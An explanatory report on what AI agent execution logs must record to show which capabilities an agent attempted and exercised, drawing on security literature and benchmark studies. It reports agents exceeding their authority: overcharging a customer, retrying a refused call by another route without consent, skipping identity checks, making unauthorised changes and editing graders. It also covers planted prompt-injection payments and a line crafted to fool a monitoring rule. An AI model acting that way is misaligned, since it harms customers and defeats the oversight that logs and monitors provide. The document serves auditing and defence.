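# What AI agent execution logs must record to show which capabilities were used

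## Agents, capabilities and levels of logging detail

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it choose and carry out actions over several steps, such as looking up a customer and then writing to them. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the instruction until the agent stops. The software around the model usually keeps a log of each run. The least detailed logs have a single line for the whole run, such as "success". The most detailed have an entry for every command, with the file or mailbox it acted on and the name of the person who allowed it. A detailed log can show which capabilities the agent used, which it tried to use and which it left unused, but a single line shows almost none of this.

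### How an agent acts

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent, following the programmer Simon Willison, as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A tool is a function that the model can call, such as a mail sender or a shell, which runs typed commands on a computer. The agent runtime is the program around the model. In the systems the paper describes, the runtime waits for an event, such as a message from a user. It then assembles a prompt from that message, the agent's instructions and memory, and descriptions of the available tools. The model returns text. If the text contains a tool call, the runtime extracts the tool's name and arguments, executes the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished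 or the runtime reaches its step limit.

The model never accesses a file or a mailbox directly. It produces a request, and the runtime carries it out. Since every tool call passes through the runtime, it is an obvious place to keep a log. Pirch and colleagues compare the runtime to an operating system's kernel, the core program through which all other programs reach the disk and the network. They compare tools to system calls, the requests that programs make of a kernel. But tools differ from system calls in a way that matters for logs. On a conventional computer, nearly every attempt to read stored data goes through the same system call, whereas an agent can reach the same file through any of several tools or through a program it starts from the shell.

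*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "tool" more broadly, for any external system an agent interacts with, such as a flight-booking website. The narrower sense suits the study of logs better, because the function that sends an email and the server that delivers it can each keep a record, and the two records may differ.

*A Model of Security Monitoring* (Bishop, 1989) distinguishes logging, which is keeping a record, from auditing, which is studying it. It illustrates the difference with a guarded building. A guard at the door writes down who enters and who leaves. In the evening, a clerk crosses out everyone who did both and checks whether the remaining people are allowed to be there at night. The clerk can use only what the guard wrote down. If the guard had only counted people, the clerk could tell that someone had stayed behind, but not who.

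### What "capability" means

In most writing about AI, a capability is a skill, such as the ability to write working code. Chan and colleagues use the word this way when they discuss agents that improve over time. In computer security, the word has an older and much narrower meaning. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder's right to access a particular object. The paper uses "permission" for a form of allowed access, such as reading or writing.

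In the third sense, which is the useful one for reading agent logs, a capability is a kind of action that the agent is able and permitted to take on a kind of resource. This is close to Saltzer and Schroeder's "permission". The capabilities that Pirch and colleagues suggest a runtime should control are of this sort: reading and writing files, running shell commands, reaching the network, sending messages, using stored passwords and keys, and calling other tools. Having a capability in this sense depends little on the model's skill. A model that writes flawless database commands still lacks the capability to delete customer records if nobody has connected it to the database.

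Capabilities and tools do not match one to one. A single mail tool can send email to both colleagues and strangers, which most companies would regard as two different capabilities. A shell can do almost anything that the account it runs under is permitted to do.

A capability is *granted* if the agent holds it or the runtime offers it, *attempted* if the agent tried to use it, whether or not it succeeded, and *exercised* if the agent used it with effect. Each needs different evidence. The grant is set in a configuration written before the run, which may not appear in the log. An attempt is a request, which the runtime can record. An exercise is a change or disclosure in another system, and that system is the best source of evidence for it. The hardest finding to support is that the agent did not use a capability, because a lack of entries is evidence only if the log would have recorded any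 use. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) formally requires a claim that every action complied with a policy to be supported by evidence that the record captured every action the claim covers.

### An invented run

In this invented example, a company wants an agent to mail customer A a summary of A's usage. An administrator grants the agent eight capabilities: reading customer records, reading invoices, running shell commands, writing files, fetching from the web, sending mail inside the company, sending mail outside it, and deleting customer records. Eight events follow.

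1. The agent reads A's record.
2. It reads the record of another customer, B.
3. It tries to delete a customer record, and the database refuses.
4. It runs a shell script.
5. The script writes a file.
6. The script contacts a host outside the company.
7. A person approves the mail.
8. The mail goes outside the company, to A.

The runtime logs the run as "success". As far as it goes this is true, since A has the summary.

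| Capability | What became of it | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Read customer records | exercised | 1, 2 |
| Read invoices | untouched | none |
| Run shell commands | exercised | 4 |
| Write files | exercised, by the script | 5 |
| Fetch from the web | exercised, through the shell | 6 |
| Send mail inside the company | untouched | none |
| Send mail outside the company | exercised, after approval | 7, 8 |
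| Delete customer records | attempted, refused | 3 |

The agent used five capabilities, was denied one, and did not try the other two. The denied capability was deletion. The administrator had granted it and the runtime offered the agent a delete function, but the database applies separate rules and rejected the request. An auditor who had only the list of grants would conclude that the agent could delete data, while one who had only a list of successful actions would not learn that it had tried.

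In event 2, the agent read B's record, which has no evident purpose in a task about A. This doesn't add to the count of five, because the capability to read customer records already covers it. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a mistaken customer number, but nobody will look for one unless the log names the record.

The approval in event 7 belongs in the log, even though it isn't an action by the agent, because it is part of the authority for event 8. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives a similar case, in which a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent tries again with altered text, and a person approves the second version. If the log records only the sent email, an auditor cannot tell a run with no blocked attempts from a retry that got around the policy.

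### Five levels of detail

A runtime could log this run in at least five ways, each of which adds to the one before.

| Level | Entries for the run | Exercised capabilities it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Run status | "success" | none of 5 |
| Steps | six steps with their times, the third marked as failed | none of 5 |
| Tool names with status | read record, done; read record, done; delete record, refused; shell, done; send mail, done | 2 of 5: read records, shell |
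| Arguments, resource and authority | the above, with the records of A and B, the record the agent tried to delete, the command line, the recipient's address, and the approver | 3 of 5: the same and outside mail |
| Confirmed effects | the above, with entries from the database, the operating system, the network and the mail server | 5 of 5 |

The step log has six entries for eight events because the runtime cannot monitor what happens inside the script. It receives only a result when the script finishes. The two missing events, the file operation and the outside contact, happen while the script is running, and neither is a tool call.

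This is also why a log of tool names works so badly. Suppose the company gave the agent seven tools, one for each capability except that a single tool sends both kinds of mail. The tool names then show that the agent read records and used the shell, if the reported status is accurate. "Send mail, done" could describe a message to a colleague or a message to A. The log is misleading about the file and the web contact, because the file tool and the web tool exist but show no calls. A reader who equated tools with capabilities would wrongly mark both as unused and might recommend withdrawing them. The log also can't confirm that the two unused capabilities went unused, since the mail might have gone to a colleague, and the script might have opened an invoice if its account had access to one.

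Logging the arguments recovers some of the missing information. The recipient's address shows that the email was addressed to someone outside, and the record numbers reveal B. The shell entry improves less, because the command line names a script but doesn't show what the script did. Even the script's full text would show only what it could do, because a branch may never have run, or a write may have failed because the disk was full.

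The remaining two capabilities need entries from the systems that the agent acted on. The operating system can record that a process wrote a file, and the network equipment can record that a machine opened a connection. On their own, these entries are poor evidence about an agent, because a record that some process wrote a file at 10:42 does not connect the file to this run or to the person whose authority the agent was using. The fifth level is useful because it builds on the fourth. For this run, only the two together make a capability-level log, which shows which capabilities the agent attempted and exercised, on what resource and under what authority.

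These counts of what each logging level reveals depend on how the designers divided the agent's functions among its tools. If the company replaced its mail tool with two, one for colleagues and one for everyone else, the log of tool names would be enough to check for the use of three capabilities instead of two, even with no addresses recorded.

### From billing records to agent logs

These questions predate AI agents. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder included least privilege among their design principles, meaning that a program or user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They meant it mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors, but they also noted that it leaves fewer programs to audit if someone misuses a privilege. By this standard, the invented agent had too many privileges from the start, since it didn't need the power to delete customers to mail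 one of them a summary.

They were less enthusiastic about what they called compromise recording, the idea that a reliable record of a loss can sometimes substitute for preventing it. Their example was an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief will get in, but the damage to the cabinet will alert the owner. They pointed out that a computer break-in usually causes no physical damage, and a clever attacker can undo the logical damage along with any internal record of it.

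*Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (James P. Anderson Co., 1980) traces audit trails, the chronological records that security officers study, to records kept for billing and other accounting purposes, which it says were rarely complete. Two of its observations apply almost unchanged to agents. First, programmers with direct access to the data could work beneath the level at which applications kept their logs, just as the shell script works beneath the level of tool calls. Second, as access controls improved, the audit trail would become virtually the only means of detecting actions that were "authorized but excessive", a phrase that also fits reading B's record. The study expressed doubt that any statistical method would catch a user who printed Snoopy calendars or extracted two records too many. The prospects for detecting such small excesses are somewhat better with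 an agent, because its task is usually written down and an auditor can compare the record numbers in the log with the customer named in the task.

The US Department of Defense turned such concerns into requirements in its evaluation criteria for secure systems, first published in 1983. According to the National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (1987), every system above the lowest grades had to be able to record the time of an event, the user behind it, its type, whether it succeeded or failed, and the name of any object the user opened or deleted. Such a log would have included the refused deletion and distinguished A's record from B's. The guide also allowed administrators to choose in advance which events to record, but warned that it is very hard to predict which ones will matter later. A bulletin from the US standards institute, NIST (1997),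 asked only for the time, the user, the program or command, and the result. An entry for the shell script could meet that description without mentioning the file or the outside host.

Bishop had meanwhile worked out what a complete log would be. His model treats a system as a sequence of states, and a log as a sequence of entries *o*₀, *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on. The log is complete if three conditions hold:

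- each entry is invertible, which means that only one combination of command, object and value could have produced it;
- *o*₀ records the starting state;
- each later entry records either the next change or the state that resulted from it.

"Send mail, done" fails the first condition because two different acts could have produced it. For questions about permissions, a log that opens with the first tool call fails the second condition, because the starting state includes the grants. Bishop also required that the observed part of the system contain everything needed to work out its own next state. A log of tool calls doesn't meet that requirement either, because a script can change files without making a tool call.

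Chan and colleagues extended this discussion to AI agents in 2024. They proposed activity logs, which record some of an agent's inputs and outputs, as one of three ways to make the use of agents visible. They treated the level of detail as a central design decision, with options ranging from high-level summaries or samples to a record of everything the agent does. They argued that more detailed logs are more useful but also more expensive and more intrusive. They wanted both the company that runs the agent and the company that provides the tool to record tool calls, because the first can see how the tool affects the agent's behaviour and the second can better see the tool's own effects.

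*Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that agents should in principle be easier to monitor than human employees, because designers can have them record their activities automatically, but finds that visibility into agents remains limited. Pirch and colleagues have since listed events that an agent's log should cover, including tool calls, permission checks, credential use, network requests and outgoing messages. They report that most agents keep a simple log file, which a malicious tool can overwrite.

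## What a record of success leaves out

A success record is a log entry that shows only that a run or step finished and whether it succeeded. Many different sequences of actions produce the same entry, so nobody can tell from the entry which actions the agent took. Suppose the company in the invented example runs its agent on the same task again. This time the agent reads A's record, a person approves the mail, and the mail goes to A. The agent opens no other records, attempts no deletion and runs no script. The runtime logs "success", as it did for the earlier run, in which the agent read B's record, tried to delete a customer and ran a script that contacted an outside host.

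The task needs only two of the eight granted capabilities: reading customer records and sending mail outside the company. The agent could leave each of the other six untouched, try it without effect, or use it. That gives 3⁶ = 729 combinations, and A could receive the summary in all of them.

Even if an auditor compared the customer database after each run with what it should contain, the two runs would look identical. Reading B's record changed nothing, the database rejected the deletion, and the file and the outside contact left traces elsewhere.

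Agents rarely seem to need to break rules to finish a task. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), eight models each made four attempts at 648 tasks. Of the 644 tasks with usable results, 86.18% had at least one run that finished without a forbidden tool call. Only 35 tasks were completed solely by runs that broke a rule.

### Successes that broke a rule

Much of the measurement comes from τ-bench, a test by the company Sierra, and its successor τ²-bench. The agent plays a customer-service representative, such as one for an airline or a shop, and a second language model plays the customer. The agent can look up and change database records and must follow a policy document. The scoring mainly compares the final state of the database with an answer key.

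Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, use the term "corrupt success" for a run that reaches the correct final state but breaks a rule on the way. Their method, procedure-aware evaluation, counts a success only if the run also passes six tests:

*U*′ = *U* · *I*₁ · *I*₂ · *I*₃ · *I*₄ · *I*₅ · *I*₆

Here *U* is 1 if the benchmark scored the run as a success and 0 if it did not. Each *I* is 1 or 0 as well:

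1. policy compliance: the agent's actions kept to the rules;
2. policy faithfulness: the agent described the rules correctly;
3. execution consistency: the agent's claims about its actions matched its tool calls;
4. data faithfulness: the prices, dates and other details it gave matched what the tools returned;
5. intent adherence: it respected the customer's stated wishes;
6. question fulfilment: it answered every direct question or explained why it didn't.

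Because the terms are multiplied, a single 0, such as for a forbidden refund, cancels the success even if the agent did well on the other five counts. Cao and colleagues ran three models four times on each task. GPT-5 judged the runs, with access to the policy, the answer key and the full transcripts.

| Model | Retail success rate, before and after the six tests | Retail successes lost | Airline success rate, before and after | Airline successes lost |
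|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79%, 58% | 27% | 60%, 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61%, 27% | 56% | 48%, 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68%, 16% | 76% | 40%, 9% | 78% |

The tests also change how the models rank, with Mistral ahead of Kimi in retail on success alone but behind it once the tests apply. Consistency drops even more. GPT-5 completed 58% of the retail tasks on all four attempts, but only 24% without a violation.

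These percentages overstate how often agents misused a capability, because several of the six tests concern what the agent said. Cao and colleagues manually reviewed all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks. Their case tables list policy-compliance errors in 13 of GPT-5's 32 cases, 14 of Kimi's 36 and 23 of Mistral's 63, but some of those were improper offers that the agent never carried out. Many of the other errors were misstatements, such as a wrong baggage allowance.

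In some cases, the agent does exceed its authority. In one, Mistral told a customer that a cabin upgrade would cost $69, the customer agreed, and Mistral then charged $209 to the customer's gift card. The booking matched the answer key, so the benchmark gave full marks. A log of the tool call and its result would contain the $209 charge, but only the conversation shows that the customer had approved $69.

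In another case, Mistral agreed to cancel a ticket that the airline's rules did not allow it to cancel, and promised a $100 certificate. The conversation ended before the agent made the tool call. Since the database had not changed, the benchmark scored the run as a success.

Reviewers confirmed 124 of the 131 cases by hand, so the judge was usually right when it reported a violation. But they checked only runs that the judge had flagged, so the number of violations it missed is unknown. GPT-5 was also judging its own runs, and earlier research has found that model judges can favour their own output.

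### Trivial violations and serious ones

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to turn an agent's own instructions and tool descriptions into a list of checkable rules. For one airline run, it produced 68 rules about the agent's output and 36 about the order of its steps. A set of evaluators, most of them prompts to GPT-5 mini, then compares the rules with the trace, the linked record of one run. The researchers applied AgentPex to 424 τ²-bench traces from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Of the 58 Claude traces with a perfect score, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation.

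This is less serious than it sounds. One rule forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message, and breaking it has almost no bearing on what the agent did to anyone's data. Breaches of this rule made up 449 of the 723 violations and occurred in 128 of Claude's 140 traces. Only 12 Claude traces had no such breach, so at least 46 of the 58 perfect traces must have had one. Nearly all of the 48 would therefore have counted as violations because of this rule alone.

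Other violations are more serious. In 11 instances Claude did arithmetic in its reply instead of calling the required calculator. In 30 it changed a record without the required check that the change had gone through, so it would have missed a silent failure. In seven instances o4-mini changed an account without verifying the customer's identity. These counts include failed runs as well as successful ones, and Sharma and colleagues don't break down the 48 by seriousness, so we don't know what share of the perfect scores hid a serious violation. The three models had similar success rates: 41.4% for Claude, 37.5% for GPT-4.1 and 38.6% for o4-mini. A company choosing between them on that basis would not have known that o4-mini sometimes skipped identity checks.

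A narrower definition of a violation gives much lower figures. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) covers 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the changes the user has authorised, and any other successful change counts as a violation. Across 11 models, 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal also made an unauthorised change. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, such as a request to forward "the" email from Alice when there were two. The agent should have asked first in these cases. On the unambiguous tasks, the share was 4.1%.

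In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), which is near the other extreme, coding agents completed over 95.1% of their tasks on average, but only 37.0% of runs were both successful and free of harm. Its tasks were built to bring out this kind of harm, so the result doesn't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use, and none of the other studies provides that estimate either. The 4.1% and 83% figures differ largely because the studies counted different things as violations, though their models and tasks also differed.

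*Task Success Is Not Enough* tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all newer than the models that Cao and colleagues or Sharma and colleagues used. No one appears to have published reruns of those two studies on later models. The newer results at least show that the problem persists in later models and that success rates are still a poor guide to it. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in 88.1% and 87.6% of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%.

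### Whether outcomes are enough

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) sorts what outcome scores hide into three groups. The first is whether a score reflects the agent's capability, which the paper uses to mean skill. Agents have copied answers from the web and edited the code that scored them, and they have also failed because a tool was missing or the grader rejected a correct answer. The second is whether the skill carries over to real work. On SWE-bench, a test of bug fixing, the software's maintainers would not have accepted about half of the passing solutions. The third is safety, and includes cases where agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

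A case study of τ-bench Airline, using 13 models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. The answer key conflicted with the policy in nine tasks, the instructions were ambiguous in eight, and the database or the grading was wrong in the other eight. The models' average pass^5, which estimates how often an agent would succeed at a task five times out of five, was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 without errors.

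Kirgis and colleagues write that performance was "under-elicited by nearly 50%", meaning that the original score understated what the agents could do. It was 48% lower than the corrected score in relative terms. No agent got better at any task. The score rose because the researchers removed the faulty tasks, on which the average must have been about 1.6%, by subtraction. Since they began their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed, removing what they found was bound to raise the average, so the result depends on their manual check that the tasks really were faulty. A team at Amazon reviewed the tasks separately and agreed with them on 41 of the 50 tasks.

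Kirgis and colleagues argue that outcomes are not enough to judge an agent by, even when the customer got the booking change they wanted. A benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will behave later, and two agents with the same score may behave quite differently. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in when the simulated customer pressed for something the policy forbade.

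That reply works for benchmarks, but a better one for a company reading its own logs is that "the outcome" covers only what someone decided to check. At least for B, the exposure of B's record is also an outcome, whether or not anyone checked for it.

Some evidence supports the objection. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) examined successful runs on the τ²-bench airline tasks and found violations in only 1 of 152 runs in one set and 10 of 189 in another. Violations were rare because a forbidden change usually leaves the database in the wrong state, so the run fails. Success is good evidence of compliance when the final check covers everything the rules protect. However, the same paper found violations in 71 of 570 successful runs on AgentDojo, a different benchmark. In 26 of those 71, the forbidden call made the change the task had asked for, so no check on whether the request had been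 carried out could have caught the violation.

Another objection, that better benchmarks would solve the problem, has some support in the case study, where Kirgis and colleagues mostly found bad tasks, which can be fixed. They answer that designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent will discover, and they found the faults by reading logs. The benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough* does better by comparing a list of permitted changes with a record of the changes the agent made, so it needs a more detailed log. Even that benchmark ignores reads and failed calls, so it would count neither the reading of B's record nor the attempted deletion in the invented run.

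### What a failed run can hide

A record of failure is just as hard to interpret. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a coding agent may fail because of a small syntax error or because it deleted an entire branch of the code, and both get the same score. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, 15.2% of all runs made an unauthorised change (11.4% met the goal and 3.8% failed). Since 10.8% of all runs failed, about 35% of failed runs included an unauthorised change, compared with 12.8% of successful runs. A company that checked only its successful runs for misuse would miss the runs where it was more common.

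*ScopeBench* (2026), which gives agents a target to reach and limits they must not cross, has similar results. A model judge found 331 runs with violations that an automatic check of the outcome had missed. In 46 of them, the agent obtained the target by forbidden means but never submitted it. In most of the others, the agent crossed the limits and still didn't get the target. This happened even with a model too weak to complete many of the tasks, so a low success rate doesn't show that an agent stayed within its permissions.

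The status of a single step can mislead in the same way. In two of the airline runs that Cao and colleagues describe, the customer wanted a refund on a travel certificate. The booking tool refused the request with "Error: Certificate cannot be used to update reservation". Kimi got around the refusal by repeating the call with the customer's gift card, without asking the customer to approve it. The answer key happened to specify the gift card, so both runs got full marks. A log that keeps only the status of each step would show an error followed by a success, just as it would for a network fault followed by an ordinary retry.

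The refused deletion in the invented run has the same problem. If the log records only "failed" for that step, the company can't tell whether the database denied permission, the agent mistyped the record number, or the connection dropped. A permission denial would show that the company's access rules had stopped the agent from deleting a customer. With either of the other causes, the company still wouldn't know whether the agent could have done it. A run may also fail because the model declined the task at the outset, perhaps without attempting anything.

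### Model judges as readers of traces

Someone has to read the detailed record, and few companies can pay people to read thousands of traces a day. Most of the studies above use language models for at least part of this work. AgentPex costs about two cents per trace. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that using an unreliable judge still leaves the judge's own errors to be caught.

The evidence on AgentPex's accuracy is thin. Human reviewers checked 13 violations that its output-rule evaluator had flagged, all from the telecom tasks, and confirmed every one. They sampled only two traces that the evaluator had passed, too few to show how much it misses. Sharma and colleagues also tested whether its scores predict which runs fail. The area under the ROC curve was 0.680, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and at one threshold the evaluator flagged 48% of the failed traces. These results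 are weak, but because a run can fail without breaking any rules, they don't really measure how well the tool finds broken ones.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested a model judge on 2,160 runs from τ²-bench. The judge gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of cases but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring in only 56.2%. Two people labelled 120 of the runs and confirmed 11 in which the agent had changed data when the policy did not allow it. The judge passed 10 or all 11 of these, depending on what it was given to read, and a stronger model passed six. When given the policy document, the stronger model caught all 11 but also marked most of the correct runs as failures.

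A rule that used no model also caught all 11. It compared whether the task called for a change to the data with whether the trace recorded one. The rule had a slight advantage over the judges, because it learned whether a change was needed from the benchmark's answer key, which a working service doesn't have. But a company could often note in advance whether a task should change anything, and the record of a change is an ordinary log entry.

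Newer judges may still have this problem. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) used a committee of Fable 5, GPT 5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. In a sample of 30 runs from one benchmark, two human annotators identified five violations, and the committee found one of them. The sample is tiny, and the annotators disagreed on three runs before settling their differences.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that finding a specific behaviour in a finished trace is much easier than acting well over thousands of steps, so a model that is a poor agent may still judge traces competently. Their judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, found 92% and 96% of the faulty airline tasks, but about a third of GPT-5's flags and a quarter of Claude's were wrong. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) partly supports the argument. Its judges agreed well with people on narrow questions, such as which files a coding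 agent had read, but struggled to decide whether the agent had followed its instructions over a long log.

It makes sense to use fixed rules wherever comparing recorded facts can answer the question, and to use model judges for questions that rules can't handle, such as whether an agent quoted the right price. The company also has to keep the traces. If it stores only the judge's verdict, it has another one-word record and can't find out later whether the judge was wrong.

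## Which permission questions a log can answer

Neither fixed rules nor model judges can use a fact that the log doesn't contain. *Auditable Agents* develops this into a short formal argument about which policies a given log is enough to check. The argument applies only to what the paper calls structural policies, which are rules that a program can check against a record, such as "this tool requires prior approval from the user".

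### Executions, records and policies

The paper describes an execution as *X* = (*A*, *S*, *ψ*, *ρ*). *A* is the set of components that took part, including agents, tools, services and people. *S* is the sequence of steps. *ψ* assigns each step to a phase of the run, and *ρ* traces responsibility for the step from whatever carried it out back to the person who started it. Each step has a type, an input, an output, a time and a context, which can include whether anyone had approved the step.

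An audit record is a sequence of entries, plus whatever protects them against alteration. Each entry is a partial observation of one or more steps, containing only some of their fields. One entry may hold the time of a message and another its recipient, so the paper combines everything the record preserves about a step into one set of fields. If the record preserves nothing about a step, the set is empty.

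Checking a policy against a record has three possible results: kept, broken, or undecidable from the record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives a hypothetical example of the third. A firm requires human approval for every email with an attachment that its agent sends outside the firm. For one such email, the agent's log shows no approval, and the firm lost the approval server's log for that hour in a storage migration. An auditor would be wrong to report a breach, because someone may have approved the email even though no surviving record shows it. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate fault.

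The idea of a third result predates AI agents. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) treats each fact in a hospital's log as true, false or unknown. Its algorithm checks as much of a privacy policy as it can and returns the rest to be checked once the log has grown. This works for a rule such as a 30-day deadline for answering a patient's request, because compliance may be unknown on day 10 but will be settled by day 31. Waiting won't settle a question that depends on record numbers if the agent log was never designed to hold them.

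### Why one missing field is enough

Proposition 1 of *Auditable Agents* states that a policy is undecidable from a run's log if the run has at least one step relevant to the policy and one field the policy requires is missing from everything the log preserves about every relevant step.

To decide whether the policy was followed, an auditor needs all the required fields, and can get them only from what the log preserves about the relevant steps. If none of those entries contains a required field, combining them doesn't supply it, and neither does adding more entries of the same kind. For example, a log whose entries all say "read record, done" contains no record number, however many entries it has.

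The paper counts a policy as decidable only if all its required fields are present, so the result depends heavily on which fields count as required. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, by many of the same researchers, gives a proof that doesn't need a list of required fields. Suppose the agent reads A's record and then B's in one run, and reads A's record twice in another. Both runs leave the same two lines, "read record, done". If the agent may read only A's record, the first run breaks the rule and the second doesn't. Anyone with only the log must give the same answer for both runs, so any definite answer would be wrong for one of them.

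This second test is also more exact. Suppose a company requires approval for mail sent outside the company. The log records that a person approved the only message the agent sent, but it omits the recipient. Checking this policy generally requires the recipient, so it is undecidable under Proposition 1. Yet the agent complied wherever the message went, because the message was approved and internal mail needs no approval. Proposition 1 is therefore most useful for designing a log, before anyone knows what the runs will contain. The next run might include an unapproved message, and the auditor would then need to know its recipient.

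The proposition also holds in only one direction. A log can contain every required field and still not be enough to determine whether the agent followed the policy, for instance if it records the recipient of one message and the approval of a different one.

### Scoring the invented run

Three of the paper's measures apply directly to the example:

- **Action coverage** is the number of relevant steps about which the log preserves at least one field, divided by the number of all relevant steps.
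- **Record fidelity** is the share of required fields that the log preserves for a step, averaged over the covered steps.
- **The share of decidable policies** is the number of policies that come out as kept or broken, divided by the number of all policies.

The log that holds only tool names and status has five entries: "read record, done" twice, "delete record, refused", "shell, done" and "send mail, done". These cover events 1 to 4 and event 8. The log misses the other three events because the approval was not a tool call, and the file write and the outside contact happened inside the script. Action coverage is therefore 5/8, or 62.5%.

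In the paper, fidelity depends on the fields needed to reconstruct a step's outside effect, and whoever applies the measure must decide which fields those are. Suppose the company requires six: the tool, its arguments, the resource it acted on, the permission in force, the decision on the request, and the result. Each of the five entries records only the tool and the result, so fidelity is 2/6, or 33%. "Refused" could count as a decision as well as a result, which would give the deletion entry three of the six fields and raise the average to 11/30, or 37%.

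Coverage is even more sensitive to such choices. If the company counted only tool calls as relevant steps, the same log would score 5/5. No one can calculate coverage from the log alone, because the total includes the steps the log missed. We know that total here because the run is invented. For a real run, the company would need to compare the log with another record, such as the mail server's.

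Fidelity can fall when a log improves. Suppose the company adds an entry for event 6 from its network equipment that records only the destination, one of six fields. Coverage rises to 6/8, but fidelity drops from 33% to 31% because the new entry lowers the average. If the company required a fidelity of at least one third, the log would now fail, even though it still contains everything it did before.

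### Four policies

Suppose the company wants to check four policies:

1. The delete tool completes no call.
2. The agent reads no customer record except that of the customer named in the task.
3. The mail tool sends nothing outside the company without prior approval.
4. After reading customer data, the agent contacts no outside host, except through the mail tool.

Only the first of the four policies (1/4) can be decided from tool names and status. The log shows one call to the delete tool, which the database refused, so the agent complied with the policy. Each row below adds one field to those in the rows above it and shows how the results change.

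| Added to the log | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names and status | kept | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Number of each record read | kept | broken | undecidable | undecidable |
| Recipient of each message | kept | broken | undecidable | undecidable |
| Approvals, with the message approved | kept | broken | kept | undecidable |
| Outside connections, tied to the shell call that made them | kept | broken | kept | broken |

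The auditor can tell whether policy 2 was followed from the record numbers and the task, which names A. The recipient shows that the message needed approval but not whether anyone gave it, so it changes no result by itself. The approval entry must come before the message is sent and identify that message, since otherwise the approval might have been for an earlier draft.

Checking Policy 4 requires a log from the operating system or the network equipment, because the runtime cannot monitor what happens inside the script. The link to the shell call also shows the order of events, because the agent ran the script after reading both records.

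With all these fields, the log has enough information to answer all four questions, but its coverage is only 7/8 because the file write is still missing. The gap doesn't affect the four answers because none of the policies mentions files. Being able to answer every question therefore shows only that the log is sufficient for the company's current policies.

The share of decidable policies also depends on which policies the company lists and how it words them. Policy 1 covers only the delete tool. If it instead prohibited any deletion of a customer record, it would be undecidable from tool names and status, because the script might have deleted a record by another route. The company could also add three similar policies that prohibit completed calls to the invoice, file and web tools. All three would come out as kept, even though the script wrote a file and contacted an outside host. The share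 of decidable policies would then rise from 1/4 to 4/7 with no change to the log.

### The same exercise on recorded runs

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) similarly checked published runs from AgentDojo against rules written in a formal logic of time. In many of these runs, an attacker has planted instructions in text that the agent reads, such as an email telling it to pay the attacker. The researchers used MonPoly, an existing program that tests such rules against sequences of events.

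On the banking tasks, a rule based only on the type of action flagged 79.2% of successful attacks, but also 44.0% of harmless runs, because legitimate tasks also involve payments. A second rule also used the payee's identity and flagged only transfers to payees who hadn't appeared earlier in the account data. It flagged 70.0% of the attacks and 24.0% of the harmless runs, though there were only 25 harmless runs, so 24.0% is six runs. In a larger set of 700 harmless runs from many models, the payee rule raised 75 fewer false alarms than the first rule. It couldn't have raised more, since it flags a subset of the transfers that the first rule flags.

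None of the 1,545 banking runs contained an approval or a timestamp, so the researchers couldn't evaluate rules that depended on either.

They also found that a field can be present but misleading. They inserted one line formatted like account data into text the agent had read, which made 94% of the flagged transfers appear to go to a known payee. When the rule was changed to accept a payee only if a lookup by the agent had returned the name, this fell to zero, and the rule caught just as many attacks. Without the planted line, the two versions of the rule gave identical results, so a test without an attacker would not have shown which was safer.

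Adding an approval field to AgentDojo's format would not have helped, because the user sends only one message per run, at the start, and so cannot approve anything the agent proposes. In τ-bench, where the user replies throughout, the researchers found explicit permission before the agent changed any data in 52.5% of 1,980 runs. None of τ-bench's 26 tools is an approval tool, so these approvals appear only in the conversation and would be missing from a log that contained only tool calls.

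### When an entry is missing

The log shows no completed call to the delete tool, which is good evidence that the agent kept policy 1 only if the runtime records every call. Otherwise, a missing entry could mean either that no call completed or that the runtime didn't record it. *Auditable Agents* acknowledges this ambiguity for the phases of a run. It suggests that logs may need explicit entries when a phase begins and ends, and leaves the measurement problem open.

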